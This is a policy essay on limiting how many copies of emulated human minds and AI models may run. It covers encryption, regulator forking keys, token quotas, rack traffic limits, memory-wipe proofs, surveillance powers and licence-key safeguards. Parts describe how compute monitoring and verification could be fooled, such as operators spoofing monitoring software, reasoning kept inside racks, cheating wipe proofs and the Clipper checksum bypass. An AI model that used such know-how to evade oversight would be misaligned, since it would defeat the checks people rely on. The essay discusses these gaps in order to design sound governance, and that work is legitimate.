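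More direct attacks on the assumptions are a bigger concern. Diamond iO also needs a newer assumption called evasive LWE. *Evasive LWE*, by Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, gives counterexamples to several versions of it. Suegami argues that design changes can prevent the known attacks, but researchers have had little time to test the assumption. An emulation would need protection for as long as anyone might want to run it. A thief could store Ana's encrypted file for 30 years and wait for someone to break the encryption.

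### Files from before the encryption

A secure home does not protect any copy of Ana outside it. Christiano's instructions include destroying the unprotected copies, but he qualifies this step with "hopefully". Before Ana could move in, a laboratory would have made images of her brain, a wiring map and probably several test versions. An employee who kept these files could run her without a home, or build her another home tied to different devices. The quantum version has the same weakness, because someone with a copy made before the quantum set-up could repeat the set-up for as many copies as they liked.

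Nobody can prove that a file has no other copies. If emulations existed for ten years before secure ways to run them became affordable, their old backups might be in dozens of places. The scanner could encrypt its data while recording, but researchers would then have to build and test the emulation under encryption too, which would be much more expensive.

A copy could also escape later. An attacker could try trillions of malicious inputs in search of a software bug, or persuade Ana to reveal her own code. Christiano suggests she might give up the ability to inspect that code.

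### Giving a regulator the forking key

Even a perfect home would not enforce a copy cap, and neither would any other encryption that the emulation controls. If Ana wanted a thousand copies, she could approve a thousand devices.

A legislature could close this gap by requiring a regulator's signature for each fork. The controller would then accept a new device only if the regulator had approved it for Ana. If the law allowed her three running copies, the regulator would approve three devices.

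| Who must approve a fork | The host copies Ana against her will | Ana exceeds her legal limit | The regulator copies Ana against her will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
| The regulator | Prevented | Prevented | Possible |
| Both | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

Requiring both signatures is the best option, since a thief who stole the regulator's key would still need Ana's agreement. The limit would apply even on smuggled chips in a hidden warehouse, where none of the metering or inspection schemes can be relied on to work. But it would not restrict speed, so one Ana could still run at ten times human speed.

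The table applies only if no unprotected file exists. An emulation that wants to multiply has a strong reason to keep one, so the regulator would have to supervise the laboratories that scan brains and make sure that each new emulation went straight into a home. At first there would probably be only a few of these laboratories, which might make them easier to watch than millions of chips, but one laboratory in a country outside the agreement could supply unprotected emulations to the rest of the world.

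The regulator would also have to stop manufacturers from certifying fake devices. Anyone able to certify one could write a program that signed two different inputs with the same counter value, and Ana would then have two timelines even though neither she nor the regulator had approved a fork. Genuine devices would wear out, and moving Ana to a new one would presumably need the same approval as a fork. If the regulator delayed or refused, she could not run anywhere.

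## Capping the number of running copies of an AI model

Nobody can test a regulator's forking key, or any other copy control, on a human emulation yet. AI language models are the nearest existing case. They do paid work, companies run them in very large numbers, and anyone with a model's file and the necessary hardware can run it. However, researchers designed most of the proposed limits on AI data centres to prevent training rather than copying.

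### What counts as a copy

An AI company serves many customers at once from one set of weights loaded onto a group of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model in May 2026, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. Each conversation also has a cache of intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. The cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

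The chips must read all the model's weights and the conversation's cache to write each token. When they handle conversations in a batch, they read the weights once for the whole batch, so a second conversation adds less than 0.1 percent to the data they read. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, total output rises until the batch reaches about 870 users. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic speed limits output, and adding users only slows each answer.

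A regulator could cap loaded sets of weights, concurrent sessions or tokens per second. Loaded weights are probably the easiest to check, because the files are large and normally stay fixed. But one set can serve thousands of users, so a cap on sets would mainly encourage companies to use larger batches.

A session is one conversation or task with its own cache. It is the closest equivalent to a running copy of an emulation because it has its own record of what it has done. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, counts copies this way, multiplying the number of loaded models by the average batch size. But sessions vary widely in speed. The forecast describes 1,000 future chips that could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster copies would produce about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

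Tokens per second measure the amount of work more directly, but the law would have to define which tokens count. Google has said it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI thinks this figure probably includes the text Google's models read, and that the models may write only about 130 million tokens a second.

### How many AI workers a company could run

The number of AI workers that some hardware can support is roughly

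copies = total tokens per second / tokens per second per worker

Epoch AI estimates that, after allowing for real-world inefficiencies, the GB200 rack could generate 400,000 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. If each worker generates 100 tokens a second, the rack supports 4,000 workers.

It is much less clear how many tokens it takes to do one worker's job. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, uses two methods to estimate this. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on software tasks that take a person an hour, for which OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens.

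| Basis for one worker | Tokens per second | Workers on one rack | Workers on OpenAI's inference hardware, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 8.3 | 48,000 | 230 million |
| Software tasks, low figure | 28 | 14,000 | 70 million |
| Round figure | 100 | 4,000 | 19 million |
| Software tasks, high figure | 280 | 1,400 | 7 million |

The last column is based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of its compute that year went to inference. One GB200 rack equals about 180 H100-equivalents under the definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The column generously assumes that all this hardware served a model like Kimi K2.6 as efficiently as the rack does, and that prompts were short. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which long coding sessions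 can reach, Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide output falls by a factor of 40, and the numbers in the table would fall by about as much.

Published estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI's 2025 article estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. In March 2026, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* gave a similar figure, 6.8 million, for the whole world, partly because it assumed that each worker needs 100 tokens a second. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would run 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, but these were fast copies doing AI research on only 6 percent of the company's compute. Older predictions collected in *Counting AGIs* range from 3 million to 100 million.

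The same data can give different counts of workers and running copies. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced 19 trillion tokens a day, which at human thinking speed is the output of about 80 million people working eight hours. Software can work 24 hours a day, so only about 26 million copies would be running at any moment. A cap meant to protect jobs would have to account for each copy doing the work of about three people.

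"Worker" also overstates what current models can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. More copies do not always produce proportionally more output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams might make the same discovery.

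### Quotas and approved models

An inference quota limits how much a model may write in a given period. AI companies already set quotas for customers, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced them at peak hours to manage demand. A regulator could instead set one quota for the whole company, perhaps enforced through compute licences. A quota of 400,000 tokens a second would allow 4,000 copies to run at once if each wrote 100 tokens a second.

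The quota would have to count tokens, not just chips or operations, because software can raise a chip's output. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 60 to 100 percent on the same hardware. But if a new model did the same job with half as many tokens, the company could still run twice as many workers without exceeding its token quota.

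Another option is to let data centres run only approved models. Cankaya lists this among the rules that the United States and China might agree on, and would apply it even to models that a company uses only internally. An approval rule could keep dangerous or secretly trained models out of use, but it would not limit the number of copies, since a company could run a million copies of an approved model.

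### Limits on the data that leaves each rack

Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese agreement, would let some data centres run finished models but not train new ones. Only training requires racks to exchange weight updates constantly, so the plan would remove the fast network between racks.

One researcher who assessed the plan in July 2026 thought this would not be enough, because the ordinary network that carries prompts and answers is also fast. The researcher suggested limiting each rack to about 10 megabytes a second, so that a full update for a model with a trillion weights would take more than a day to send. But compressing the updates and sending them less often might reduce the slowdown in training to about tenfold, far short of the researcher's target of a thousandfold.

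Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on traffic between two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. A threshold of 1 megabyte a second therefore separated training from everything else they tried. A training method that synchronises the servers only once every 500 steps reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second were still easy to detect.

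The test was small, and the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin say makes it trivial to fool. Loading a model also exceeds the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that. The method cannot show which of two models is running.

Traffic limits would do little to restrict copies. At two bytes per token, a rack generating 400,000 tokens a second sends out 0.8 megabytes a second, well below the 10-megabyte-per-second limit. A regulator who wanted no more than 1,000 workers at 100 tokens a second each could lower the limit to 0.2 megabytes a second. But AI models often write long private reasoning before they give a short answer, and the reasoning can stay inside the rack. If only one token in a hundred left the rack, even the lower limit would not restrict the number of workers.

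### Memory wipes

A rack that cannot send updates quickly might still train by itself and build up changes in its memory. Plan A proposes wiping the memory regularly. In the researcher's account, the operator could then reload only approved files. The verifier needs proof that the operator has erased everything.

The engineering firm Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes initial experiments with such a proof. It works like a surprise memory test, with random requests and a strict deadline, but the machine fills its memory with numbers that it calculates from a short starting value. An operator could cheat by keeping old data in part of the memory and recalculating the missing numbers on demand, so each number has to take too long to recalculate. If a machine can do *r* calculations a second and the deadline is *d* seconds, the test is secure when

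*r* × *d* < *g*

where *g* is the smallest number of calculations needed to recover a missing value. The firm's processor could do 40.9 million a second. With a deadline of a thousandth of a second, a cheat could do 40,900 calculations, so the firm designed the test to require at least 65,536.

The firm tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaling up the results, it estimated that wiping one GB200 tray, a single server in a rack, would take about 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. Disks are slow to fill, and one test drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160. An obvious solution is to keep disks outside the rack, and the firm plans to study how a data centre could do this.

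If wiping the whole rack also took 43 minutes, a daily wipe would take up about 3 percent of an AI company's running time. Wipes are useful against hidden training, but they don't prevent excess copies because the company could reload the approved weights afterwards and start as many sessions as before.

A cap would need a separate count of sessions. Cankaya's proposed system could provide some of the evidence, because its records are meant to identify every forward pass (one run of input through the model), the hardware it ran on and when it ran. The verifier could pick a random minute, ask the operator how many sessions were active and check a sample by replay. The operator could still put two workers' tasks into one long conversation and call it a single session, so a sensible cap would probably limit both sessions and tokens.

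### Existing rules on concurrent copies

As of December 2026, no law, published company policy or draft agreement appears to limit how many copies of an AI model may run at once. The closest rules are MIRI's draft agreement, which restricts training, and customer quotas, which limit what one account can use. Under such quotas, a company can still add customers and run as many copies as it likes for itself. Cankaya's list of example rules does not include a copy cap.

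Plan A limits the capability of AI systems but not the number that may run. *Introducing Plan A* describes a future in which "millions to billions" of AI systems as capable as top human experts do most white-collar work, while governments pay every citizen a dividend. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan preferred heavily restricting the supply of chips. That would limit copies indirectly, but the commenter wanted to slow the development of superintelligence.

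There may be no cap on copies because nobody with influence has wanted one. AI companies earn more by running more copies, and the safety proposals focus on what a model can do. The lack of a rule is therefore weak evidence about whether a cap is technically possible.

### What carries over to emulations

A future regulator of emulations would face almost the same difficulty in choosing a unit, so experience with metering tokens and auditing AI sessions could help.

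Batching would help much less with emulations. Thousands of AI sessions can share one set of weights, but two copies of Ana could share only the emulator program, since each needs her own changing connections. Hardware therefore limits the number of emulations much more tightly. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 7 million workers was based partly on 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using for inference. At the low estimate for a human mind, the same hardware could do enough arithmetic for about 100,000 emulations, but it could hold only about 770 in fast memory if each H100-equivalent has 80 gigabytes.

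Limits on traffic between racks would also slow a large emulation while leaving AI sessions unaffected. A 50-terabyte mind would fill four GB200 racks. Suppose each rack holds a quarter of the 100 million groups of neurons in the low estimate, and sends one four-byte value per group 1,000 times a second. Each rack would then send 100 gigabytes a second, 10,000 times the proposed limit. A data centre that complied could run this emulation at only about a ten-thousandth of human speed. The limit would stop slowing emulations once a whole mind fitted in one rack. Nvidia's GB300 rack already has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory.

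The greatest difference is that a wipe can permanently destroy an emulation's memories. If a company deletes an AI session's cache, it can rebuild the cache from the text of the conversation and loses only a little computing time. Ana's memories exist only in her saved state and couldn't be restored from a transcript. If the law let a data centre reload only files approved in advance, every wipe would erase everything she had experienced since her file was approved. A rule for emulations would have to let the host save her current state, with a lineage record linking it to the approved one. Some people think AI sessions might have experiences too, in which case ending them could also do harm, but the case for protecting a faithful copy of a human being is much stronger.

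A cap on emulations alone would also do little to protect wages if AI models could do the same jobs. A law firm barred from running a second Ana could rent AI sessions instead, and one rack might run thousands of them.

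## Surveillance and the power to switch minds off

To enforce a copy cap, an authority needs some information about other people's computers and the power to stop them. If those computers run AI systems, mistakes and abuses mostly lose companies money and compromise users' privacy. With emulations, the authority might be reading a person's thoughts, and it would also stop that person if it stopped the computer.

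### Three kinds of intrusion

Records about chips are the least intrusive and reveal about as much as a vehicle register. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that limits on AI hardware are by far the easiest to impose without overriding individual rights. It adds that a limit on the number of computing operations can apply equally to every company, whereas a licensing agency may favour established ones.

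Records about programs reveal more, such as that Ana, the emulated lawyer, was running in a particular building on Tuesday night.

Access to the contents of a mind is far more serious. An official who obtains Ana's memory in readable form has her mind file, and could start a copy and question it. Anyone who can inspect a mind can therefore also copy it, unless the inspection takes place inside a sealed machine.

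How much of each a copy cap needs depends mainly on the size of the computer that can run an emulation.

| | Emulations fit only in data centres | One fits on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Records about chips | Large groups of AI chips | Almost every capable computer |
| Records about programs | Reports from licensed hosts, and checks for hidden work at other large sites | Reports from every capable computer, or a lock on unapproved programs |
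| Contents of minds | None for counting; limited inspection where someone suspects abuse | The same in principle, but potentially in any home |

Monitoring data centres looks manageable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme involves installing single-purpose monitoring hardware and building a jointly verified data centre for privacy-preserving computations. Gloria Z similarly suggests that preventing misuse may not require collecting personal data if every run has to pass through approved access controls. Anonymous permits for running copies follow the same idea.

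Home computers are much harder to police. Suppose that a billion of them could run an emulation and 1,000 did so illegally. Police searching homes at random would have to search a million on average to find one case. Since no free country would accept that, controls would probably have to be built into every computer.

Home computers are still far from being able to hold an emulated mind. At the low estimate, a mind would fill the memory of about 2,100 gaming cards. If a card's memory doubled every four years, a single card could hold a mind in about 44 years. But human emulation is probably decades away too, so home computers might be able to hold a mind not long after the first copy caps are introduced.

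### The dispute over Plan A

Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese agreement on AI, started an argument about similar powers in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduced it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Besides registration and inspections, it would eventually put software on data-centre chips to let either government halt them at any time. Several critics called this a "global panopticon".

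Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to the plan, answered with the comparison to controlled medicines. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax have to register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Alexander deals with these rules as a doctor and finds them very annoying. They cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and the country has not become a dictatorship. He expects Plan A to move chip making from about the middle of US industries to the 95th percentile for regulatory annoyance.

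Alexander also thinks critics overlook the surveillance they already live with. Banks monitor ordinary purchases. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would at least require consumer AI services to stop keeping users' data.

That last claim is open to a serious objection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan would send nearly all AI use through data centres where governments could read the traffic with optical taps. If businesses and politicians rely on AI for everything, as the plan predicts, governments would have access to almost everything. According to the critique, the promise not to keep data would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic version would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection,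 so only about one millionth would be fully protected. The critique also points out that a government could drop the privacy promise and keep the rest of the plan.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be a bigger problem under the alternatives because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained and regulated it. This may be true, but it does not explain what would stop a government from removing the privacy rule later, and the critic seems right on that point.

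Zvi Mowshowitz collects more of the debate in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The writer Ramez Naam accepted that the plan had anti-authoritarian aims but thought its proposals violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and restrict searches. Mowshowitz replied that existing US policies violate that spirit more, and for worse reasons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, traced the disagreement to forecasts about AI. Someone confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 may accept controls that would be indefensible if AI remains a normal technology.

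The danger of superintelligence cannot justify a cap on copying emulations, and such a cap has no natural end. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that keeping dangerous AI off ever-cheaper hardware indefinitely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and that the plan should be complete before then. But a society that wanted to cap copies would presumably still want to once an emulation could run on a desktop computer.

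### When the regulated object houses a person

The comparison with medicines works fairly well for chip factories and dealers, but much less well for a chip that is running someone. A patient whose prescription goes missing may become ill, but a missing licence can stop an emulation from thinking at all. Suppose an emulation runs on 625 chips, each of which needs a new licence every week, and one renewal in 10,000 fails. If one missing licence is enough to pause the emulation, she will be paused about three times a year. Spare licences would help, though not in a general shortage.

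The medicines database records patients as well as pharmacies. An equivalent database for emulations would record where every emulated person is running. Anonymous permits could avoid that, but legislators who followed the medicines model closely would build the more intrusive version.

A care home is probably a better comparison for an emulation host. In England, inspectors can enter a care home and interview residents in private, because residents may be unable to leave or complain. An inspector of emulations could likewise talk to Ana without reading her memory. The host might show the inspector a contented copy while mistreating another, so inspectors would also need a count of the copies on the site.

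### The case for inspection from the emulations' side

Bostrom and Shulman propose an equivalent of child protection services for digital minds. The need may be even greater than it is for children, because a captive emulation might meet nobody except the captor, whereas a mistreated child usually meets a teacher, a doctor or a neighbour at some point. If the captor ran the emulation at ten times human speed, she would experience ten months of mistreatment for every month that officials delayed.

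Emulations could also have economic reasons to support inspection. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of copies may earn its living from its skills and knowledge, which a competitor could gain through a single act of piracy. They also doubt that consent is enough to prevent exploitation, since one unusually compliant person could make enough copies of itself to form a large underclass. Minimum wages and safety rules would do little to protect emulated workers if they could not be enforced on private computers.

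Their argument goes further for very powerful AI systems, which might create conscious beings within their own thoughts and mistreat them. Regulators might therefore have to monitor even the private thinking of such systems. This gives little reason to monitor Ana's thoughts, because a faithful emulation imagines other people the way a human does, and nobody suggests monitoring what humans imagine.

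### Private thought and general-purpose computers

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought. It allows governments to restrict how people act on their beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. In practice, much of the protection has come from the difficulty of reading thoughts inside a skull. An emulation's mind runs on a computer, so her privacy depends on encryption and on the conduct of whoever controls the machine.

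The best-known case for leaving private computers alone comes from the writer Cory Doctorow. In a 2011 talk in Berlin, *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*, Doctorow predicted that the fight over copyright would be the first of many. Other industries and governments would also ask for a computer that runs every program except the ones they fear, which nobody knows how to build. The closest substitute is an ordinary computer with software that monitors the owner, overrides the owner's instructions, and resists removal, since the owner would otherwise delete it. Doctorow's argument applies even if some of the feared programs are harmful.

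The argument is weak against a rule that covers only emulation hosts, because they could run emulations on locked machines while everyone else's computers stayed as they were. It becomes strong once an emulation fits on a home computer. Plan A's fallback of redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI would face the same difficulty, and emulations might be even harder to exclude, since they mostly need memory lookups and simple arithmetic.

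However, Doctorow was mainly defending owners, and the owner of a computer may not be the person living in it. The owner's control protects Ana from the state if she owns her machine, but it protects a kidnapper if the kidnapper owns it. A law could give the right to refuse interference to the occupant instead, but officials would need a way to find out whether there was an occupant and what she wanted.

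The Clipper chip is a precedent for official access built into hardware. The US government announced it in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while still letting police listen to them. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies. The chip sent an extra block of data with every call, and officials with legal authority and both parts of the key could use it to decrypt the call. The encryption method was secret. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it did.

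That year, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a way to use the encryption without giving the police access. The receiving chip tested the extra block with a 16-bit checksum, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks until one worked, and that block would contain nothing useful to investigators. The government abandoned the scheme within a few years. Clipper was also voluntary, so criminals could buy other encryption products. An illegal emulation farm could likewise buy unlocked chips for as long as they were available.

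### Who controls the licence keys

Under a licensing scheme in which chips stop running unless their licenses are renewed, an authority can stop a chip by doing nothing. An official might silence an emulated journalist by failing to process her host's renewal form, without issuing an order that a court could review.

Much depends on how long licences last. Suppose that *N* emulations have licences of *L* days, with renewal dates spread evenly. If the authority stops renewing them, the number it has paused after *t* days is

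*N* × *t* / *L*

as long as *t* is no greater than *L*. With a million emulations and 30-day licences, about 33,000 people stop each day, and a court has some time to intervene before most of the population is affected. With one-day licences, everyone has stopped by the next day. Daily licences would stop operators from saving up computation for polling day, but they would also make it easy for a government to pause its opponents' voters that day and blame a technical fault.

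Keys could also be stolen. If chips obey signed stop orders or software updates, a thief with the right key could halt them all, or threaten to unless someone paid. If the stolen key can only issue licences, the regulator still has to cancel it, but chips that recognise only that key will then reject every new licence. To avoid this, each chip would need to recognise a second key, stored separately from the first, before it ran any emulation.

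Bostrom and Shulman warn that a security breach in a digital society could lead to mass murder or the forced alteration of minds, and that one shared vulnerability could expose many victims at once. They also point out that the attacker has more to gain than in a physical war, because replacing a population of digital minds leaves the hardware intact for the attacker's own workers, while killing a human population destroys a country's economic production.

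Under Plan A, set out in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, countries intentionally enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either side can stop the other's chips if it accepts losing its own. The critic who doubted the plan's privacy promise also doubts that this arrangement would be stable. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but there is no equally clear signal that AI has become dangerous. An erratic leader might halt the chips for an unrelated reason, or a country that depended less on AI might do it to gain an advantage. If emulated people lived in these data centres, each government could threaten to switch off the other's citizens.

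Buterin finds one merit in the design. A button that stops everyone's chips, including those of whoever presses it, concentrates power less than one that a few actors can use selectively against people they dislike. But a copy cap needs a selective button, because it has to stop one illegal host without pausing everyone else, and an official could use the same button to pause a single dissident.

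### The rights of a paused emulation

Bostrom and Shulman compare resuming an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma. On this view, a pause with a complete saved state is not death, but the paused person can still lose a great deal. Her children may grow up, her clients may leave, and her knowledge of the law may go out of date.

Pausing someone is also cheap. If disks cost $20 a terabyte, a government could store a 50-terabyte mind for about $1,000, plus the cost of replacing disks and keeping a backup. Human prisoners can cost tens of thousands of dollars a year each, and they can protest by writing letters or going on hunger strike, which a paused person can't do. Because pausing people costs little and they can't protest, a government might do it for minor reasons and be slow to resume them.

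The law on coma patients offers a starting point for protecting paused emulations. A person in a coma keeps her property and stays married, and someone else can make decisions for her. A paused emulation would need a representative who could go to court, a fixed date by which the authority had to resume her or justify the delay, and a ban on altering her file or running it secretly. Her right to be resumed would also be worth little unless someone had to pay for the hardware. That would be the most expensive requirement, at $110,000 a year on the low estimate, even without allowing for memory limits.

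The hardest cases would be illegal copies. Suppose that a host with a licence for 50 emulations has been running a 51st for three years. The extra copy did not break the law by existing, and she now has memories that none of the other copies share. Deleting her looks very much like killing someone for the host's offence, and pausing her indefinitely is not much better. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would make producing them less rewarding without ending their lives. The regulator could let her continue, charge the host for her upkeep and take one permit from the host's future allowance. That would fail if the host had no money or had never held a permit, and each copy allowed to continue would then push the total above the cap.

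### Safeguards

The most obvious protection is to divide the licence key among several holders. For example, five independent bodies could each have a key, and a licence would need signatures from some number of them.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Holders who must collude to issue an illegal licence | Holders who can stop everyone by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | All 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
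| 5 of 5 | 5 | Any 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes illegal copying harder but makes it easier to pause a population. For emulations, requiring three of five signatures is probably safer than requiring all five. The key-holders also have to be independent in practice. Both agencies that were to hold the Clipper keys belonged to the executive branch, so a president could have pressured both. The key-holders for a copy cap might include a court and a body elected by the emulations, but in an authoritarian state all five institutions could still obey the same person.

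Courts could require officials to justify a pause before it happens. Licences would then renew automatically unless a judge had ordered otherwise, so officials couldn't silence someone by failing to process a renewal. But hearings take time, and victims of abuse need help at once. A reasonable compromise might let officials move a suspected victim to a safe host immediately, but require a hearing before they pause anyone for exceeding a copy limit. Secret hearings would be a weak protection. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected about a dozen, although the government changed or withdrew some after judges raised concerns.

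A wrongful pause can be reversed if the person's state was saved. A hash recorded at the time of the pause can also prove that the saved file is unchanged when the person resumes, but it cannot rule out that someone ran and interrogated a copy in the meantime. Encrypting the file with a key that only the person's representative holds would help, provided that no unencrypted copy had already leaked.

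Surveillance powers could expire automatically unless the legislature renewed them. Expiry dates have a mixed record. Several powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to end in 2005, but Congress kept extending them, and the main ones lapsed only in 2020. The law could also leave powers to monitor emulations inactive until someone had run a human emulation. Buterin suggests a related idea for AI, in which both sides agree in advance on events that would make them more open to a slowdown or pause. Mowshowitz doubts that people would honour such agreements, since they have rushed past many supposed red lines before.

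The agreement behind these powers might also collapse before the powers expire. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors put the chance that the US-Chinese deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at about 50 percent. A copy cap would need to last much longer. Engineers would have to decide what the chips do if nobody is left to sign licences. Letting the chips keep running would end the cap, and an operator might try to fake the regulator's disappearance. But shutting them down would stop every emulation under the scheme, which is so much worse that the chips should probably keep running after a long enough silence from the regulator.

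Publishing the design of the chips and monitoring software would let outsiders look for flaws like the one Blaze found, and for hidden ways to stop a particular person. But a published design does not prove that a factory followed it, and checking a finished chip can mean destroying it. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with trusted execution environments. Openness also does not make the rules fair. Gloria Z points out that hardware can prove a program is running unaltered, but the user still has to find out whether that program protects personal data or keeps all of it.

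Size thresholds do the most to protect people who have nothing to do with emulations. A rule that applied only to sites with more than 100 AI chips would exempt homes and most offices, and it would give officials no excuse to read what ran there. At the low estimate, it would also cover every site able to hold a whole mind in fast memory. The regulator would have to lower this threshold over time, but a legislature could fix a minimum, for example by exempting any computer that runs from an ordinary household socket. This would keep monitoring out of private homes, but once a computer that small could hold a mind, the police would need a tip-off and a warrant to find one held captive.
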